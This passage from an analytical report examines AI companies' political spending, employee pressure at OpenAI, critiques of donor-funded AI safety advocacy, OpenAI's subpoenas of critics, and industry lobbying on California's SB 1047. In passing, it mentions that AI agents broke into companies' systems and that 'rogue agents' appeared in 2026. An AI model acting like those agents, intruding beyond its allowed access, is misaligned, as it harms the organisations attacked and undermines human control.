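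Even so, $25 million is over a hundred times what the seven OpenAI employees had given to Guardrails. If their objections stopped the gift, complaining at work had a far larger effect than their donations. Losing the money had less practical effect on Leading the Future, which still had more than $20 million unspent in mid-October.

Employees can do this because they are so hard to replace. In 2025 developers offered a few elite researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and one OpenAI investor thought AI companies must embrace regulation to keep such people, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. This adds a term to the earlier condition for a company to support a rule, that its gains over rivals (*R*) and savings on other rules (*S*) exceed its own costs (*C*). If opposing the rule would drive away researchers worth *L* to the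 company, it has a financial reason to support the rule when

*R* + *S* + *L* > *C*.

Where *L* is large, a company might back a rule that gives it no advantage over its rivals. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators, while a spokesperson attributed the change to what the company was seeing in its own technology. Both explanations could be true, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

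This leverage has limits. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate. *L* would also shrink if developers needed fewer human researchers.

### The charge of industry influence

Some critics of money in politics don't accept that Anthropic is on the public's side. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which works on campaign finance law, groups Anthropic with its opponents. It uses "Big AI" to mean a small set of companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Together they had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the 2026 elections. The Center argued that when an industry's leaders dominate the debate about how to regulate it, they drown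 out everyone else and tend to get the policies they paid for. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) also combined the two sides' spending, reporting that the Public First and Leading the Future networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

Anthropic has a fair reply to part of this. The Center described an effort to elect sympathetic candidates, and Anthropic had ruled out using its $40 million for that, though the restriction has the weakness described above. The company could also say that most Americans want more regulation, and that Leading the Future would have spent its money almost unopposed if nobody had funded the other side.

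That reply is about the results of the spending, but the Center is mainly worried about who gets to decide. People who told a pollster that the government should do more about AI did not choose Anthropic's list of priorities, and few of them probably had a view on chip exports. The Center wants fuller disclosure, stricter separation between candidates and outside groups, and eventually an end to unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires. Those changes would restrict Amodei's $1 million as well as Brockman's $25 million. Until then, Anthropic has a reasonable case for giving money to match an opponent's influence, but doing so gives the public no more say than before.

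### Rules that a developer can live with

A company that pays for a campaign can also steer it towards rules that suit the company. In *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire*, Gallagher (2026) thought it dangerous to let AI companies fund safety initiatives when they want to frame regulation in their favour. People close to the companies told Curi that executives now regard some regulation as inevitable and try to shape it rather than simply resist it. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, a transparency law, fits this account.

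Anthropic's July announcement fits less well, because in it the company wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and asked for considerably more. The table compares the requests in Anthropic's two announcements with the ladder of rules from transparency to a pause.

| Kind of rule | What Anthropic asked for |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Public disclosure of test results and of how developers manage risks |
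| Outside audit | Independent evaluation of models that pose catastrophic risks |
| Liability | Civil penalties to enforce safe practices, but nothing on a duty of care or on paying for harm |
| Licensing | A way for government to slow or block the deployment of dangerous models, but no licence to train or release them |
| Pause | Nothing |

The most surprising request is for the power to block deployment, which resembles what the Center for AI Policy had asked Congress for. A regulator could use that power against Anthropic's own models, perhaps at great cost to the company, so Anthropic was asking for more than rules it already meets. However, the request commits Anthropic to little. The priorities it gave Public First Action in February did not include such a power, and in July it described the new gift only as one way to raise "the salience of this urgent policy debate".

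Neither announcement backed strict liability, a licence to train frontier models or a pause in development. Staff donations supported slightly stronger regulation, because some went to Wiener, whose vetoed SB 1047 went well beyond transparency. But the laws that Bores and Wiener got passed are transparency laws, and none of the gifts described here went to the groups that want a pause. Donors who favour the strictest rules still have to pay for most of the campaigning for them.

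### How long the money will last

Anthropic's interests could also change. By September 2026 it and OpenAI were each worth close to $1 trillion and preparing to go public. Public shareholders may be less patient with a company that pays to have its own products blocked. Allies of President Trump had opened what Curi called a new front against Anthropic and the safety advocates around it, so further gifts could hurt the company politically in Washington. A pledge can also fall through, as Brockman's promised $25 million did when giving it became awkward. Anthropic has announced two gifts but has not committed to a third.

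Supporters can point out that a law would stay in force even if the company lost interest in it, which is a reason to use the money quickly. Staff gifts make the campaign less dependent on decisions at one company, although those gifts would shrink if the researchers' shares lost value. Public First Action has raised more than $60 million from other donors, so it could probably survive without Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell how many of those donors also make their living from AI.

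## The argument against policy campaigns run on donors' money

Some critics object to donors steering policy at all, whether the money comes from a foundation, a billionaire or an AI company. They complain that donors hide their influence, draw attention away from more urgent problems, spread fear that helps particular firms, and hold power that nobody voted to give them.

### Fellows in congressional offices

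The best-known charge of hidden influence came from Politico, where Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find temporary government posts. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such staff.

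Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's main allies on AI legislation, each had one of the fellows working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest and thought fellows should not work on issues where their funder wanted particular policies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected an attempt to hide the fellows' ties and called for full disclosure.

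Bordelon established who paid the fellows, where they worked and how Open Philanthropy was connected to AI companies. The article did not identify any clause a fellow had written or any senator whose mind a fellow had changed. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Heinrich's said senior aides supervised theirs. So the suggestion that the fellows had tilted bills towards their funder's views remained unproven. It would be hard to prove, because a senator who already worries about AI is more likely to take on an AI fellow.

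Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. However, Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

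The programme was not secret either. Open Philanthropy publicly advertised for fellows, named congressional offices among the possible hosts, and published the names of the first 15. Anyone could have looked up who was paying, but a constituent who met a fellow in a senator's office would have had no reason to. Disclosure in the office itself would fix that, but it would not satisfy Stretton, who objected to the arrangement itself as well as to how few people knew about it.

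Zwetsloot also argued that congressional offices need technical experts so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. If Congress banned donor-funded fellows and hired nobody in their place, it would have to rely more on the companies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has already placed AI fellows in Congress with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others. Zwetsloot said he would prefer Congress to pay for its own experts. Horizon's salaries run from $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to a notice from Rutgers University. At $190,000 each, 15 experts would cost less than $3 million a year.

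A better example of hidden influence in the same article involves RAND, a large think tank. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risk the same month. RAND said that the proposal was unfinished and that funders could not influence its conclusions. There is no evidence that the grant paid for the proposal, but the public had no way to find the proposal, unlike the fellows' names.

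### Present harms and future ones

Other critics object more to what donors ask for than to secrecy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that talk of existential danger would draw lawmakers away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought Congress might make only one serious attempt at AI legislation before moving on. If so, a law about catastrophe would take the place of one about discrimination. Green-Lowe's estimate of staffers' time supports this worry, since one briefing on extinction could use up all the time a staffer has for AI that year.

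Money can also affect who counts as an expert. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that ignores the engineers who study drones hitting passenger jets and spends its money on bloggers who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones at people. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, objects that mainstream debate treats conclusions drawn from speculative beliefs about AI as settled fact. On this view, generous funding can make one group's assumptions look like a consensus.

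Donors give far less for work on present harms, such as that of the European AI & Society Fund, than for AI safety. But cutting AI safety funding would not necessarily increase funding for work on present harms. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, it might well move the money to global health or animal welfare.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people to test whether concern about one kind of AI risk displaces concern about another. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This result applies to the public, though. A congressional committee has limited time, so work on one risk could still leave less time for the other.

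An agency that can inspect a model for dangerous capabilities has much of the access and staff it would need to test the same model for discrimination. But the law has to require both, and SB 53 calls for developers to assess catastrophic risk, not bias in hiring or lending.

Greenwood's comparison was also out of date when it appeared. By September 2026 AI agents had broken into companies' systems, so loss of control over AI was no longer purely hypothetical. The two camps had moved closer together too. In 2023 Public Citizen helped organise a congressional briefing on civil rights as a counterweight to the groups focused on catastrophe, and in October 2026 it was a partner in the walkouts for a freeze on AI development.

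### The charge of manufactured fear

The Trump administration and its allies in the technology industry accuse the same donors of something close to fraud. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, began in October 2025 by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (full statement in Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

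A month later Sacks widened the charge to what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he drew on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups working on existential risk from AI and traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

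By September 2026 other officials had joined in, criticising effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that many AI safety donors belong to. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Department of War had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The same month Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI.

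This accusation is strongest when several seemingly separate sources share a funder. Suppose a donor pays for a think tank's report, the journalist who covers it and the group that quotes the coverage to a senator. The senator may count three independent warnings when there is only one, even if everyone involved is sincere. Weiss-Blatt's map helps identify such cases, but it can't show that they are typical, because the groups on it might agree without coordinating. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister".

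The $1 billion is also a poor measure of propaganda, since it covers all work to study or reduce existential risk, most of which is research and training. If direct advocacy received 2.5% of it, the share that the former Center for AI Policy fellow's source had guessed for the field, it would come to $25 million. The comparison with China proves little, because the two countries differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth as well as in their AI safety donors.

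Adelstein's other reply, from 2025, now looks weaker. He said most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction that billionaires talked about. In a September 2026 Politico poll cited by Forlini, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Public opinion had moved towards the donors' concern, as Sacks would predict. But the donors may not have caused the change, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just issued their own loud warnings and the news was full of reports about rogue agents. Forlini also noted that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown after the administration began attacking the "doomers".

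Regulatory capture is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Raji had made a version of it from the left in 2023, warning that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that rules aimed at frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones that build less dangerous systems. Whether he was right depends on which models a law covers, and many AI experts disagreed with him about licensing. Sacks's case against Anthropic is harder to make because Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, saying it "looks like picking winners". A company seeking regulatory capture would be expected to welcome licensing.

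Sacks's opponents answered by pointing to his own money. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accused him of steering AI policy to benefit the industry while holding extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency. Such investments are a reason to check his claims, just as donors' investments in developers are a reason to check their grantees' claims, but they don't make either side wrong about AI.

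### OpenAI's subpoenas

Besides making accusations, OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand information about its critics' funders. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued to stop its conversion into a for-profit company. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), OpenAI began serving subpoenas in August 2025 on nonprofits that had criticised the conversion, and at least seven recipients had come forward by October. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind the nonprofits, but it also asked them for much more information.

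| Recipient | Some of what OpenAI asked for |
|---|---|
| The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee | Every funder, with dates and amounts; all documents on OpenAI's governance and restructuring |
| Encode, which worked on SB 53 | Documents and communications about SB 53 and its potential effect on OpenAI |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Documents on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the conversion |
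| San Francisco Foundation | Its relationship with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta; anything on OpenAI's structure |

OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with a commercial rival. OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

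OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk funded Encode. Encode denied it, but it had received a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which got some of its early money from Musk. OpenAI could have settled that point with a short list of donors. It also requested Encode's correspondence about a bill that California was still debating, which it did not need for that purpose and which made the subpoenas look like an attempt to learn how the bill's supporters were lobbying. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

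OpenAI seems to have got little from the groups that described what happened after its requests. Encode formally objected and handed over nothing, and its lawyer Nathan Calvin had heard no more as of 10 October (Goldman (2025), *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, learned from lawyers that he did not have to produce everything. In August the court had said it was reconsidering how much OpenAI could demand, and at the end of the month a magistrate judge blocked further requests about Musk's offer to buy the company (Koenig (2025), *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). In 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late (TIME, *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles*), which ended the trial that had been OpenAI's reason for the requests.

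The subpoenas still did damage. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, and Calvin thought this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston could not get legal insurance afterwards, and at least one insurer cited the dispute. His group had brought in less than $75,000 the year before, so an ordinary legal bill could have forced it to close.

A public register of large donors would let voters judge a group's independence. But a company that demands the donors' names and private emails of a group campaigning to regulate it could frighten off the group's supporters and sources. The Supreme Court recognised this danger in 1958, when it stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to reveal its members' names. Disclosure rules that apply to everyone, and only to large gifts, would answer most of Kwon's question without exposing small groups to their opponents.

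### Power without elections

Even a donor who disclosed everything, chose the right problem and had no stake in any company would still have far more say than other citizens. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, examined that inequality in *Just Giving* (2018). His argument against large foundations runs roughly like this:

1. Citizens of a democracy should have something like an equal say in public policy.
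2. A foundation lets a rich person turn private wealth into influence over public matters.
3. Nobody can vote the foundation out, and it has no customers to lose. The people who know its work best are its grantees, who have good reason not to criticise it.
4. Other taxpayers subsidise the foundation, because the donor's deduction reduces public revenue.
5. The law lets the foundation exist for ever, so a donor's wishes can outlive the donor.
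6. Foundations therefore need a justification beyond the donor's generosity or right to spend money freely.

Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026), in *Gilded Giving 2026*, put the tax subsidy at up to 73 cents for each dollar that an ultra-wealthy American gives. That is about twice what the income tax deduction alone can save, presumably because the donor also avoids capital gains and estate taxes. They also describe concentrated private wealth as "accountable to almost no one".

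The point about subsidy hardly applies to gifts to 501(c)(4) groups and super PACs, which are generally not tax-deductible. Reich's first three premises still apply to these gifts. A billionaire who gives taxed income to a super PAC still has much more power than an ordinary voter.

Reich thought foundations' freedom from elections and markets could be useful, and he did not conclude that governments should abolish them. Politicians look to the next election and companies to their profits, but a foundation can pay for an experiment that may take decades to succeed or may fail completely. If it succeeds, the public can decide through its government whether to adopt the result. Reich also considered the defence that many donors support many visions of the public good, but he gave more weight to the discoveries that such experiments could produce.

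AI safety research fits the discovery argument well. Its benefits may be far off, no company can capture most of them, and in the early years few voters had heard of the subject. Lobbying fits less well. In Reich's account, the donor pays to find something out and then the public decides, whereas a lobbyist tries to influence the decision itself. Defenders can say that legislators still have the final vote and that someone has to explain good ideas to Congress. That defense seems right for briefing legislators, but less so for spending millions of dollars to replace those who disagree.

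The defence based on variety among donors is weak here because Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the AI safety money that its staff's opinions affect which organisations exist. More donors with different views would help, even if total funding stayed the same.

In a 2016 article titled "Policy Plutocrats", the political scientist Kristin Goss used that term for rich people who give in order to change government policy. It covers much more than giving through foundations. Someone like Moskovitz can pay for research through one organisation and give to politicians as an individual, so rules that restrict only one legal form of giving do not affect most of the influence.

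Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, studied how such money changes the groups that receive it. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003) she described the federations that once dominated American civic life, such as the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, which had local chapters, dues and elected officers. The Legion drafted the GI Bill, which sent millions of veterans to college after the Second World War, and its chapters campaigned for it. From the 1960s, professionally run groups took over much of this role. They had offices in Washington and raised money from foundations and mailing lists, so they didn't need members who met, argued and chose their leaders. Skocpol later saw the lack of such members as a weakness in the campaign for the US climate bill that failed in 2010.

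Most AI advocacy groups resemble the professional kind. Encode had three full-time employees when it helped pass SB 53, and the Center for AI Policy had ten at most. ControlAI could send appeals to the 2 million supporters it plans to list, but they couldn't vote out its director. PauseAI's local chapters come closest to Skocpol's federations, and they have had trouble paying for themselves. Donors could help by matching members' dues instead of covering a whole budget, so that a group would lose money if its members left. Donors in a hurry might find that slow, since the federations took decades to build.

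### When most voters already agree

The democratic objection is hardest to apply when a donor campaigns for something most people want. In the poll Anthropic cited in February 2026, 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. If legislators ignore that majority because companies have better lobbyists, a donor who pays for lobbyists on the other side may bring policy closer to what an equal vote would produce.

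Someone who accepts Reich's first premise can still object that the donor chooses which popular policy to promote. Voters may want cheaper medicine, safer roads and stricter AI rules, but if rich donors fund campaigns only for the AI rules, lawmakers will hear about those more often than voters would have chosen. Still, this is a smaller wrong than paying to defeat what the public wants.

The reply based on public opinion depends on what the public has agreed to. People who say the government is "not doing enough" may want it to protect children from chatbots, stop job losses, require audits or ban superintelligence. Support can also fall when a question mentions drawbacks. If half of the 69% withdrew their support on hearing that a particular bill would delay useful products, about 35% would support the bill, but its sponsors could still truthfully say that most Americans want more regulation.

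The Politico result is even further from an endorsement. A person who sees a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity might favour a treaty, or might think slowing down would only let China build the same thing first. A poll about risk also doesn't show that voters care enough to change their vote. In the 2025 poll that Transformer cited, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI.

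A donor who relies on public support should therefore poll on the bill itself, using a question that includes its main duties, its costs and the best argument against it, and publish the result even if disappointing. Votes by elected representatives are better evidence on some points. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to drop the moratorium on state AI laws decided a specific question, so groups that campaigned to keep state laws could fairly cite it. Neither that vote nor the 2026 polls gave a mandate for licensing, strict liability or a pause.

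## How developers treated bills that would bind them

Polls had not settled which rules voters wanted, so legislators had to work out the details with whoever came to see them, and AI companies came often. The case for independent donors assumes that these companies resist binding rules. The companies usually reply that they support regulation and object only to badly designed bills. Their actions on particular bills are the best test of both claims, although a company can oppose a bad bill for good reasons.

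### How companies lobby

Most lobbying happens in private, so researchers rely partly on people who have seen it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, a foundation's grantmakers, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who was working for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The table lists the channels of influence that interviewees most often called important, with an example of each.

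| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the US a race with China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that cannot afford to train large models |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data while publicising good uses of AI |
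| Status | 7 | Dismissing outside experts as out of date because they don't build AI |

Seven interviews also covered influence over the media. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time, two years before AI companies and investors began spending heavily on elections.

Developers employ policy staff and hire outside firms, often ones with former congressional aides who know the people writing the bills. Trade associations let a company oppose a bill without being named. One congressional staffer said these associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Officials can mistake an association's position for the whole industry's view, even though the association's largest members may have decided it.

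Companies can also steer a debate toward technical questions, which they know more about than anyone else. A former staffer compared arguing with them on these questions to challenging the military over statistics that only the military can produce. But legislators need technical advice to write a workable law, and companies have much of the expertise, so they often give helpful and self-interested advice in the same meeting.

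The interviews give little support to Stigler's idea that large firms seek regulation to keep out competitors. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using policy against rivals. One of those three thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. But the former staffer described large companies that wanted to turn their existing practices into law so competitors would have to match them.

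Wei and colleagues also wrote that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, but they cited press reports for this, not their interviews. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy. The sample was small and came partly from personal referrals. The interviews ended in the month that Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California, so they do not cover what companies did once a strict bill had a real chance of passing.

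### What the spending figures leave out

Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

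Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, both company records (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). In the second quarter they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). Meta spent far more, with $5.99 million in the second quarter and, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), $5.9 million in the third.

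These totals are weak evidence of who opposes regulation. Companies must disclose which subjects they lobbied on, but not which side they took. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in both quarters while asking for stricter rules. Its lobbying subjects included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Both companies also lobbied on copyright and defence procurement, which have little to do with whether the law should bind frontier developers.

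Spending rose again as Congress began to discuss stricter bills. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, put the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, more than the sum of the companies' own totals, perhaps because POGO included payments to outside firms. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, given Anthropic's lobbying and its gifts to Public First Action.

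The federal figures also omit lobbying in state capitals, where companies fought over the bills that came closest to binding them.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 is the best test because it went well beyond transparency and reached the governor's desk. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. It also covered modified versions of those models if the changes cost at least $10 million (Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). The bill would have required developers to have a safety protocol, an annual audit and a shutdown capability, to meet a duty of care, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have set up a state board to oversee the rules (AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*).

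The maximum penalties rose with the cost of the computing power used to train the model. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), they were 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. That comes to $10 million and $30 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power, or $100 million and $300 million for one trained with $1 billion. SB 53's maximum is $1 million regardless of the model's cost.

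In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill by proposing it and helping a legislator pass it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, none of them a developer: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, and Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power. The Action Fund's sister charity had received about $9 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, and Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute. Independent donors had thus helped to build the organisations behind the bill, though the grants to the charity are not evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for lobbying on it.

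Wiener called SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" that would codify what large AI companies had already promised to do, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. But under the bill, a company that broke those promises could have faced a lawsuit and a penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars, which gave companies a reason not to support it.

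### What each company asked for

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It proposed that the state focus on punishing developers whose negligence led to catastrophe. It did not want officials to dictate safety practices, or to penalise a company for inadequate ones, before any harm had occurred. It also opposed creating a new state agency for frontier models.

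Wiener accepted much of this in August. The bill lost the new agency but kept a smaller oversight board. The Attorney General could seek penalties only if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and could otherwise ask a court to order a company to comply. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, whereas earlier versions had required "reasonable assurance" that it would not happen. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August, so critics had plenty of chances to win changes.

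On 21 August Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. Anthropic had therefore both weakened the bill and helped it. The amendments are a serious loss to anyone who thinks prevention requires penalties before a disaster, but may be an improvement to anyone who thinks the original bill would have failed or forced companies into useless safety procedures.

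OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter dated the same day, after most of the concessions had been made. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported his aim of developing frontier AI safely but that the federal government should regulate the technology. Its main reason was that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security. It also warned of a "patchwork of state laws" and predicted that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill.

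Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with objections. Meta was particularly concerned about models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. It releases many such models and cannot withdraw one after others have copied and altered it. Meta argued that the threat of liability would discourage developers from releasing models openly.

NetChoice (2024), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, asked Newsom to veto the bill in a joint letter with seven other organisations, including Chamber of Progress and the Bay Area Council. They acknowledged that Wiener had amended the bill in good faith, but said the amendments could not fix its basic flaw of regulating the development of models instead of their misuse.

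Elon Musk, who runs xAI, broke with the other companies. He posted on 26 August that supporting the bill was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass it. Musk had worried publicly about AI for years, so he may well have meant it. He could also have hoped the bill would hurt OpenAI, an older competitor, more than xAI.

### How sound the objections were

OpenAI had a reasonable case for federal regulation. Federal agencies know far more than California's agencies about nuclear and biological weapons, and one national rule would be easier for developers to follow than fifty different state rules. But California could not make Congress act. OpenAI's letter named three federal bills it supported, which would have backed a federal AI safety institute, widened access to computing power for research and funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have put a safety duty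 on developers. If California had deferred to Congress in 2024, frontier developers would have had no binding rule.

The warning about companies leaving was weaker. SB 1047 applied to any company doing business in California, so a developer could not have escaped it by moving its headquarters to Texas unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Some engineers might still have moved, and a company might have delayed releasing a model in California, as Representative Zoe Lofgren had warned. The letter includes no estimate of how likely either was.

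The trade groups' more serious argument was that the law should punish whoever misuses a model, since developers can't control everything their customers do. That approach makes sense for fraud, where the threat of prison deters many offenders and a court can order them to repay the victim. It works badly against someone who wants to kill thousands of people with a pathogen, because nobody can undo the harm and the attacker may not care about punishment. The reasonable care standard would have required only sensible precautions from developers, and the shutdown requirement covered only models they directly controlled. Even so, a company releasing open models could not have known in advance what a court would consider reasonable.

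The trade groups also objected to how the bill defined the models it covered. It would have priced a training run at the average market price of cloud computing, although large customers negotiate private discounts. If a developer paid $80 million for a run that would cost $120 million at list prices, lawyers could argue over whether the law applied. This was a fair criticism of the drafting, but it would have mattered only for models near the threshold. The bill let a state agency revise the definition over time, which the groups considered another source of uncertainty.

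Their claim that the dangers were "entirely theoretical" was largely true of mass casualties in August 2024. But a state cannot prevent the first mass-casualty attack if it waits for that attack before regulating. The rogue agents of 2026 have also made the claim less convincing as a general view of AI risk.

Some of the objections were good reasons to amend the bill, and together they do not prove that the companies opposed all regulation. But the two most prominent objections, that states should not regulate frontier models and that the law should not regulate model development, would have ruled out nearly any state law on the subject.

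These themes are common in the industry's lobbying. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the arguments most often used to justify industry influence were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest. An argument can serve a company's interests and still be correct, so legislators can't judge it by its popularity with lobbyists.

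### The employees' letter and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day (the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). In September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta urged Newsom to sign it (Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm and to adopt reasonable safeguards.

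The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google, Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and the head of legal at xAI. Their letter is good evidence that people with direct experience of frontier AI considered the duties workable. It is weaker evidence of what most employees thought, since the people who signed already supported the bill. Many signatories had also left the companies whose positions they were contradicting, so they risked less by speaking up.

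Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, joined the developers in opposing the bill, as did San Francisco's mayor and the US Chamber of Commerce. Eight members of California's congressional delegation had written to Newsom against it.

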